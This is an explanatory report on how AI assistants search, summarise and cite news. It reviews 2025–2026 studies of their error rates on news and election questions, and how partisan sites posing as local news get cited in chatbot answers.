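# Reputation and trust infrastructure for AI agents that relay information

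## How an AI assistant relays information, and what trusting it involves

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are well-known examples. Early versions answered only from what the model had learned in training. Current ones can also search the web, read some of the results and write an answer with links to the pages. An assistant that works this way relays information by passing on what other people found out and published, usually shortened and reworded.

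Newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers also relay information, and readers have long used bylines, published corrections and reputation to tell the good ones from the bad. A growing minority of people now get news from AI assistants, for which the equivalents are new or missing. "Trust infrastructure" is a loose term for these equivalents, and it covers ratings of publishers, citations that readers can check, digital signatures that tie a page to its publisher, and records of an assistant's past performance. How much each of these helps depends on which step of the relay goes wrong.

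### From the question to the answer

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant, "My neighbour says the council voted on the tram extension last night. Did it pass, and what will it cost us?" Seconds later, the assistant replies that the council narrowly approved the line, at a cost of 240 million, and gives two links. The reply doesn't show most of the steps the assistant took to produce it.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed view of those steps in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the search queries, results and citations. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies.

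The model either searches or answers from memory, and models vary widely in how often they search. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's words and does not normally display. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, the number of prompts it searched for fell from 634 to 478. The choice of model still mattered more than the instructions. More searching does not guarantee a better answer. On the prompts where each model searched, an automated judge scored GPT-5.3-chat's factuality at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without, but scored Claude's slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

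If the model searches, it first rewrites the question. It leaves out the neighbour and sends the search engine something like "council vote tram extension cost" plus the name of a city, which it may take from earlier in the conversation. In the donated chats, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. ChatGPT averaged three queries per prompt. Later queries grow more specific as the model picks up names and dates from earlier results, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the first results concern a different tram line, the follow-up queries may name that one.

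The search engine then returns a short list of pages. ChatGPT receives about 14 addresses per query and 43 per prompt, and DeepSeek about 5 and 14. Each platform has its own engine, and the engines tend to return different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received and were absent from Claude's. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and compared the 100 sites that each cited most. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with search shared about 40 of those sites with ordinary Google results, a 25% overlap on the measure they used. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found the same kind of divergence when six chatbots answered questions about the same news events. The resident's choice of assistant therefore partly determines which local papers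 can appear, and nothing in the answer shows that a page is missing.

A model may read only part of a page before answering. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes each result from its search tool for models as a title, a web address and a snippet of content, and lists fetching a page as a separate operation. An answer based on a few lines of preview will look the same as one based on the full article.

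The model then writes the answer, combining retrieved text with what it learned in training. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had models check each claim against the pages. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform. Other claims matched a page that the answer cited elsewhere. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer never mentioned. The researchers found no source for at least 15% to 20% of claims. These presumably came from training data, and on ChatGPT they scored 2.84 for factuality, against 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported. So in the tram answer, the vote might come from the linked newspaper, the 240 million from an unlinked blog and the opening date from training data, all stated in the same tone. *Seeing to Think?*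 (2026) makes the related point that fluent conversational prose blurs the distinction between what the system generated and what it took from outside evidence.

Signs of doubt can also disappear at this stage. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's words when it answered from memory and 1.5% when it searched. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, they made up 1.0%. The 40% drop within GPT-4o-mini is a cleaner measurement than the 60% drop to Google's figure, which compares two companies' models. Words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%. A system that has just looked something up ought to hedge less, but a reader of the finished answer cannot tell whether it hedges less because the sources were confident or because their doubts were lost in the rewriting.

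The assistant's last step is to add citations. In the donated chats, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the addresses its searches returned, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a citation consists of the page's address and title, plus the start and end positions of the part of the answer it applies to. It doesn't identify the sentence in the page that is supposed to support that part, so readers have to find it themselves.

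### Relying on a machine and trusting a speaker

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything people learn from someone else's say-so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of being told that your team won last night. You are clearly justified in believing this if the speaker is a friend who is a reliable sports reporter, but it is much less clear that you are if the speaker is a stranger. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a report by default, so long as nothing counts against it. Both views have awkward implications. Reductionism seems to imply that a traveller shouldn't accept directions from a passer-by, and non-reductionism seems to imply that a reader may believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website.

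The blogger case gets worse when an assistant relays the post. Someone who visits the blog sees reasons for doubt, such as the missing name, the amateur layout and the advertisements for gold coins. An assistant that restates the post in its own words tends to leave these out. A default permission to believe is only safe if such warning signs reach the hearer.

Trust also differs from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* attributes the standard distinction to the philosopher Annette Baier: a person who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but don't feel betrayed when one breaks. To trust someone is to count on their competence and willingness while accepting the risk of betrayal, and monitoring them past a certain point means trusting them less.

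The philosopher Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot, like a clock, can be neither sincere nor insincere. Sincerity requires that what a speaker says could differ from what the speaker believes, and he thinks chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. He asks whether a chatbot deserves even the thin kind of trust he gives a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, and he advises withholding that too unless one has a reason for it that one can explain clearly. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set aside the question of inner states and ask only whether a system reliably behaves as an honest informant would.

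A reader with a question about trams doesn't need to settle that dispute. The fuller notion of trust does apply to the company that runs the assistant. A user who learned that the company had sold a place in the answer without disclosing it would reasonably feel betrayed. So the reader relies on the system, which calls for evidence of its accuracy, and trusts the company, which calls for evidence of its motives. Citations and audits mainly reduce how much the reader has to trust the company.

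### Goldman's grounds for believing an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His experts speak from their own knowledge, but an assistant answering a news question is closer to what he calls an expert in the weak sense, someone who knows the state of the evidence and who has said what about it.

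Laypeople can seldom judge an expert's premises, so Goldman looks at how experts argue with each other. An expert who answers every objection while the rival leaves some unanswered probably knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of expertise, because well-coached witnesses have them too. In AI assistants, these signs are almost worthless. Magnus observes that people who write like physicists tend to know some physics, because people learn the two together, but a model can produce the style whatever the content. Laypeople can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, for example by looking for the vote in the council's minutes.

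Agreement is where Goldman's treatment is most exact. Let *H* be the claim that the vote passed, and let *X* and *Y* be reports of it by two outlets. The weight of both reports together is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not }H)}$$

If *Y* repeats whatever *X* publishes, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the extra report adds nothing. The fraction also equals 1 when *Y* copies only some of the time, as long as *Y* is just as likely to follow *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. As a hypothetical example, if an outlet is four times as likely to report that a vote passed when it did pass as when it didn't, two independent outlets multiply the odds that it passed by 16, while five rewrites of one agency story multiply them by 4. An assistant that shows five links has not told the reader whether the reports are independent.

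Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. Later evidence that chatbots draw on different sources counts somewhat against his view, although different sites can still carry the same news agency story.

People can also judge AI assistants by third-party appraisals, such as tests and benchmark scores. But these results go out of date faster than a doctor's examination result, because companies change assistants often. Evaluators who use the developer interface may also be testing a different product from the one the public uses. In Amani and colleagues' data, Grok cited 1.8% of its search results in donated chats and 25.5% through the developer interface. Prompts and model versions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is too large to ignore.

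In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. For an AI assistant, the relevant interests are those of the company that runs it and of the publishers and advertisers who want to appear in its answers. If someone discloses these interests, readers can weigh them much as they would a human expert's.

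Goldman suspects that track record may be the best evidence, but laypeople would then have to score answers they couldn't have given themselves. He answers that they can later check some statements they couldn't judge at first. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. This happens constantly with news, as when next year's budget shows the tram's real cost.

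Magnus doubts that the method transfers, because a chatbot's accuracy on a topic the user knows may predict little about its accuracy on other topics. His examples date from 2023, when the ChatGPT he used could not look anything up, and search has since made much of what he says about ability outdated. His doubt still applies when one person checks a handful of answers. It applies much less to a record of thousands of answers, sorted by topic and version, which an individual reader could not keep.

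### Conditions for an assistant, and the chain they apply to

Goldman ended by asking what "communicational intermediaries" might turn blind trust in experts into justified belief. Marchal and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, in effect ask what such an intermediary would have to be like if it were an AI system. They propose three conditions:

- **Demonstrable competence.** The system passes expert-supervised tests in the field concerned, keeps up as facts change, and distinguishes established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It can also assess the reliability of other agents that feed it information.
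- **Falsifiability.** The system makes claims in a form that someone could prove wrong, with an audit trail of the evidence, the tools and the criteria for vetting sources. On request it states what would overturn its conclusion.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** The system avoids asserting falsehoods, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions when evidence goes against them.

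This proposal has not been tested experimentally, and its authors acknowledge some of the obstacles. A model's account of its own reasoning can be a plausible story made up after the fact. Detailed explanations tire readers, and simply being given an explanation can make them overconfident. The authors also argue that trustworthiness comes partly from surrounding institutions, just as peer review and penalties for dishonesty help make human experts trustworthy. Their three conditions have no direct counterpart to Goldman's evidence about interests, so a system could score well on all of them in testing while its operator had commercial reasons to favour certain sources.

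Put together, the steps of the relay and the grounds for belief leave a reader with four separate questions:

1. **Is the source good?** The local news site behind the tram answer may often get budgets wrong.
2. **Does the answer match the source?** The site may have given 240 million as the cost of the whole network, and the assistant may have attached the figure to the extension.
3. **Is the source who it says it is?** The page may be an imitation of the newspaper's site.
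4. **Does the intermediary have reason to be honest?** The company may earn more from answers that please, or from the sources it favours.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. An accurate summary of a bad source is still a bad answer, and a valid signature can confirm who published a claim even when the claim is false.

Even without impostors or bad motives, small errors add up along the chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the source is right 95% of the time, the assistant finds the right page 90% of the time, and it reports the page correctly 95% of the time. If these steps fail independently, all three succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of cases. If failures cluster on hard questions, all three could succeed in as many as 90% of cases, and if failures never coincide, in 80%.

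Accuracy could be higher than 81%, because some of the remaining 19% of answers may still be correct. The wrong page may contain the right figure, the model may reproduce it from training, or two errors may cancel out. If a third of those answers were correct, accuracy would be about 87%.

In this example, improving the least reliable step, retrieval, would help most. Perfect retrieval would raise the 81% to 90%, while a perfect source would raise it to about 86%. It is realistic to treat retrieval as the least reliable step, since Suzgun and colleagues traced most errors in their news test to it. Adding a step lowers accuracy further. If another assistant reads the first one's answer and passes it on correctly 95% of the time, the 81% falls to 77%.

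## How often assistants misreport the news, and at which step

Published error rates for AI assistants on news and election questions range from zero to 90%, even though most of the tests covered the same handful of products. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions, the definition of an error, and the grading, which was done by a journalist, against an answer key, or by another AI model.

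### What counts as an error

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC on how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They took the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

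The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Its companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the finding by presenting the 45% as a rate of misrepresentation. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and an answer with correct facts but no links counted as a sourcing failure. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%.

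Gemini also raised the overall rate of significant sourcing issues. It had them in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Going by the raw counts in the report's appendix, the rate without Gemini would have been 18%.

These results are for mid-2025 products, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's sample fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, but the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which if anything should have hidden some of the improvement. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

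The definition of an error mattered even more in results from Forum AI, which builds tests of AI systems with help from journalists and policy experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers four chatbots gave about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error.

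### Questions with one right answer

Suzgun and colleagues reduced the need for judgement by using an answer key. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected that day's stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and six chatbots with web search answered them the same day. The questions were about details, such as how many detainees Iraq had received from Syria according to a named spokesman.

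Four systems scored above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the questions right and Grok 4 got 95.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little. The scores are still impressive overall, given that the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024 on an earlier benchmark of questions about recent news.

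People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the researchers repeated the test on a single day in April, with and without the options. Accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. One day is a small sample, but the 71% figure is the better guide to ordinary use. Even that may be too high, because BBC stories are prominent on the web and the test questions were more precise than most people's.

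### Who judges

An answer key can be used to grade a single detail, but not a page of prose with 15 or 20 claims in it. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe Forum AI's method for grading longer answers like these. They gave 3,135 prompts to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, in the versions current on 10 May 2026. About half the prompts came from real online discussions, and experts or AI models wrote the rest. Software split each answer into separate claims, and an AI judge checked each one, searching the web where necessary.

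To check whether the judge could be trusted, Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience label a few hundred claims by hand. The specialists often disagreed about whether a claim was false, scoring 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Whether that is true depends on how many states count as "most" and how openly they have to say it. The specialists agreed much more often on what kind of source a citation was (0.83).

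Senior experts settled the disputes, and the AI judge matched the final labels on about 74% of the test claims. When it erred, it tended to call true claims false. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these apparent mistakes and found that in 60% of them the judge was correct or there was real ambiguity. One claim, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some had not.

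Even a low error rate in the judge greatly affects the headline figure when that figure is the share of answers with *any* false claim. If a judge wrongly flags one true claim in a hundred, about 16% of answers with 17 claims, all true, will appear to contain an error.

The factuality judge, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, rated 91.1% of GPT-5.5's answers free of false claims, compared with 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. A model might well be lenient towards its own answers, but favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, because human analysts who tested chatbots on voting rules a month later also put GPT-5.5 first and Gemini second, with Claude and Grok well behind.

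### Errors come in clusters

Claude's answers contained about 17 checkable claims each, and the judge marked 4.3% of claims false. If every claim had the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the others in the answer, the share of answers with at least one false claim would be

$$1-(1-0.043)^{17}\approx 0.53$$

The observed share was 41%. The same calculation overshoots for all four models:

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim, if errors were independent | Answers with a false claim, observed |
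|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

The errors are therefore concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if they were independent, and each affected answer contains more of them. Claude's answers with at least one false claim contain roughly 1.8 false claims on average, compared with the 1.4 expected if errors were independent.

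The arithmetic is approximate because Wilde and colleagues averaged the false-claim percentages across answers instead of pooling all the claims. Answers also vary in length, which lowers the predicted share even when errors are independent, but not by enough to close the gap unless the variation is extreme. If the standard deviation of Claude's answer length were half the average, the prediction would fall only from 53% to about 50%.

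Errors would cluster like this if many of them began with the pages an assistant retrieves, since one outdated or irrelevant page can supply several claims. Because errors cluster, a reader who catches one mistake has good reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

Longer answers are more likely to contain a false claim because they make more claims. If Gemini made 17 claims per answer, as Claude does, its error rate per claim would predict a false claim in 41% of answers instead of 30%. A good part of Gemini's lead over Claude therefore comes from making fewer claims. That isn't true of GPT-5.5, whose error rate per claim is about a fifth of Claude's.

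### Voting questions in 2026

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested assistants with questions about how to vote, where a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They had already written full answers from official sources, and seven analysts compared the models' answers with these.

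In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 6% were out of date and 6% were simply wrong. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave election day as 4 November when it was the 3rd. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. One could fairly report the overall error rate as 29% or 12%, depending on whether omissions count.

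The 12% is close to the result of a later test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on research that Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned on seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

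The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, collected nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained verifiable factual errors in 2025. In the 2026 follow-up, which covered Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, neither assistant's answers contained any such errors.

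A few months later, De la Fuente and colleagues found many errors in assistants' answers about those same three states. They had picked states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and several of their questions were about the changes. States United counted errors such as wrong candidates and wrong polling places, so an assistant could pass its test and still fail theirs. Even answers with no factual errors could leave out information, and across the study the assistants directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

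Companies have some grounds to dispute the June results. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. They also tested before a planned improvement to ChatGPT. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, OpenAI announced that from autumn 2026 ChatGPT would take registration deadlines, polling places and similar details from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that maintains voting data. We can't tell whether this helped by comparing ChatGPT's October result of one in ten with its June result, because the questions were different.

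### Which step fails

Suzgun and colleagues went furthest in tracing errors to a step. They had three AI models sort all 1,497 wrong answers in their February test into eight categories:

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search produced nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a page on the right topic that gave different details |
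| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the evidence it had found |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model had the right page and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model mixed up dates or used old information |
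| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model lost a word that mattered, such as "proposed" |

The top two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, or 79% if we exclude formatting errors, which are a by-product of the test. The boundaries between categories are imprecise, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of cases. Still, a separate experiment supports the importance of search, since switching it off for the North American questions cut accuracy by 31 to 46 points, depending on the model.

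About a third of the errors in this test are source divergence, where the model faithfully repeated a source that differed from the one the examiners had in mind. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping sources gave 10% to 12%, and models that answered from the English sources were marked wrong. They did not report the article's figure, but they may not have misinformed anyone.

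The voting study offers another way to tell whether errors come from the available pages or from how models use them, which is to check whether all the models fail together. In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it. Five of the six models said five business days, which was the rule until a temporary law replaced it. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona answers fully right, and the scores were close together. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard for any of the models to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the right information could evidently be found, and some models used it much better than others.

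How someone asks a question also affects what the model looks for. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by post, 9 mentioned the number and only 4 explained that a ballot without it could still count.

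Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models almost always extract the right answer once they have the right page, but the broadcasters' study is less reassuring. In the appendix to their report, the EBU and BBC list 464 answers with significant factual inaccuracies. In 288 of these (62%), the assistant had inaccurately reproduced material from the broadcaster it cited. For instance, ChatGPT said that police reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, but the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. Among answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the wording or the named speaker.

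The models in that study were older, which accounts for some of the difference, but the test format probably accounts for more. Picking one of five options requires the model to find a single detail and gives it little opportunity to reverse the order of events or reword a quotation. The finding that most errors come from retrieval is solid for looking up facts, but nobody has yet shown that rewriting introduces as few errors in prose answers.

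### Questions in Hindi and Spanish

All six chatbots in the Suzgun and colleagues test did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The drop was specific to Hindi, since French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English. The models tended to miss the Hindi article and answer from English pages on the same subject, as with the merchant sailors, though they had no trouble understanding Hindi. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, while the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi had 2.2%.

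Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which are difficult in every language, although Hindi still trailed on education stories alone. All the searches also came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English results, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

In the voting study, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Omissions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones but more often left out an exception or a deadline. In October, Gardner found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

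### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how models handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about North American stories and added a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer". In one question, they told models that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had died, then asked who the six survivors were. The tempting option listed the nine victims, six friends and three guides, so a model could have noticed the problem by counting.

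Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions did much worse when the questions contained a false premise. Their scores ranged from 70% (Grok 4) to 19% (GPT-5), and guessing would give about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 spotted 59% and answered 70% correctly, apparently because its searches often turned up the true facts anyway.

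The researchers designed these questions to catch models out, so the results don't show how often ordinary users are misled. Models did much better on well-known falsehoods. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions about disputed claims, such as voting-machine tampering and votes by noncitizens, and the models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists and officials have spent years debunking those stories, so a search easily finds the rebuttal. It can't find one for a detail that a single user got wrong about yesterday's avalanche, because no one has published it. The same pattern may also appear within the voting study, where models did better on specific past allegations of fraud than on vaguer subjects, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina.

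### More citations and better sources do not mean fewer errors

A lack of links is a sign that an answer may be unreliable. In the voting study, only a third of answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were, probably because the model hadn't searched.

Counting links is little help in judging an assistant's accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave sources least often, in 85% of answers, and was right 94% of the time. GPT-5 gave them in 98% of answers and was right 85% of the time. Across the six models, the correlation between citing and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the voting results are consistent with this finding. The two most accurate models there were GPT-5.5, which made 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, and Gemini 3.5 Flash,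 which made 2,648, 38% of them to government sites.

Source quality is no better a guide to which model to believe. Wilde and colleagues scored every cited source from 0 to 100, based on its type (an official record, a scholarly article, a news report, an informal post) and whether a state controls it. Claude had the highest average score, 81.5, but 41% of its answers contained a false claim, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5, which averaged 74.3. The score doesn't measure whether the source was right on the point or whether the linked page supports the sentence that cites it, and it leaves out answers that cite nothing.

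The broadcasters' study contains a similar mismatch. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing of the four assistants in 2025, but the fewest significant problems with general factual accuracy, excluding quotations. Journalists found such problems in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the others.

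## How weak sources become authoritative answers

In source laundering, material from a weak or partisan source gains authority because an assistant restates it without saying what the source is. The assistant can report a page accurately and still mislead the reader, for instance by presenting a campaign group's page as local journalism. Tests that count factual errors mostly miss this, since every fact in the answer may be right.

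Political groups disguised their messages as local news before AI assistants existed. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) describes a network of at least 51 sites, with names like the Mile High Sentinel, that Democratic operatives set up in contested states. Candidates cited the sites in their advertisements, which made a party's message look like a newspaper's reporting. Journalists call such sites "pink slime", and most contain no local reporting. According to the Tow Center's *"Pink Slime" Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, the vast majority belong to one network, Metric Media, which has more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups.

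The Morning Mirror, a site with no masthead or bylines, did not appear to attract any audience, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That was a serious weakness when a site had to draw its own visitors, but it matters much less now because a site that nobody visits can still reach people through an AI assistant's answers.

### From a new website to a cited source

In October 2026, reporters at the US public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. This example illustrates the whole process by which weak sources become authoritative answers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes the investigation in detail.

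First, someone publishes a page. An unknown operator set up a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon on 15 September. NPR found 16 stories on the site, all about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate.

Next, the page fits the question better than established coverage does. A newspaper might cover the cost of living halfway through an article about the whole race. The Beacon had articles about one candidate's policies, so it closely matched a search for candidates and affordability. Search engines also weigh a site's standing, but that does little to filter out weak sources when no well-known site has a page on the exact subject.

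The assistant then retrieves the page and restates it. ChatGPT listed McCann first, said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Beacon. That may be true, but 16 stories about one candidate will make his plans look detailed whatever his opponents propose, so the ranking may reflect how hard the site's operator worked.

Finally, the warning signs disappear from the answer. Anyone who browsed the Beacon could see that it covered only one politician, and NPR noted that most sites in the same network were openly partisan. The answer gave only the site's name, which sounds like a newspaper's. The citation made matters worse here, because a reader would probably have been warier of a link to the McCann campaign.

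### Why thinly covered subjects are most exposed

A search engine returns the best matches that exist, however poor they are. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void. There are thousands of established pages about the Pope, but for a city council candidate there may be only the candidate's own site and whatever someone else has put up. When NPR asked about five Michigan council candidates covered by the Wolverine State Report, another site in the network, ChatGPT cited that site every time.

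An invented subject is the extreme case because it has no other coverage. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a journalist who claimed in a single blog post to be a champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features repeated the claim within 24 hours.

Even a broad question can lead into a data void, because assistants tend to make their follow-up queries more specific. Someone who asks about control of Congress may get an answer that draws on a search about a single district.

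Reliable publishers also leave chatbots with fewer good sources on some subjects than they could have. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that chatbots rarely use paywalled articles, even ones that rank high in an ordinary Google search. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, more often than misinformation sites do. Publishers have good commercial reasons to use paywalls and block crawlers, but free partisan pages then face less competition. WTOP also reports that chatbots are more likely to refer to local news than to national news, which favours any site that can pass for a local paper.

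Small languages may have the same problem without anyone trying to exploit it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic information service that could search the web, and found no citation of RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. Of the references to news outlets that the researchers could match to survey data, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. This second finding is weaker because an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to its articles, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

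### Two tests before the 2026 midterms

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions and published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

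The percentages correspond to 24 answers from each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
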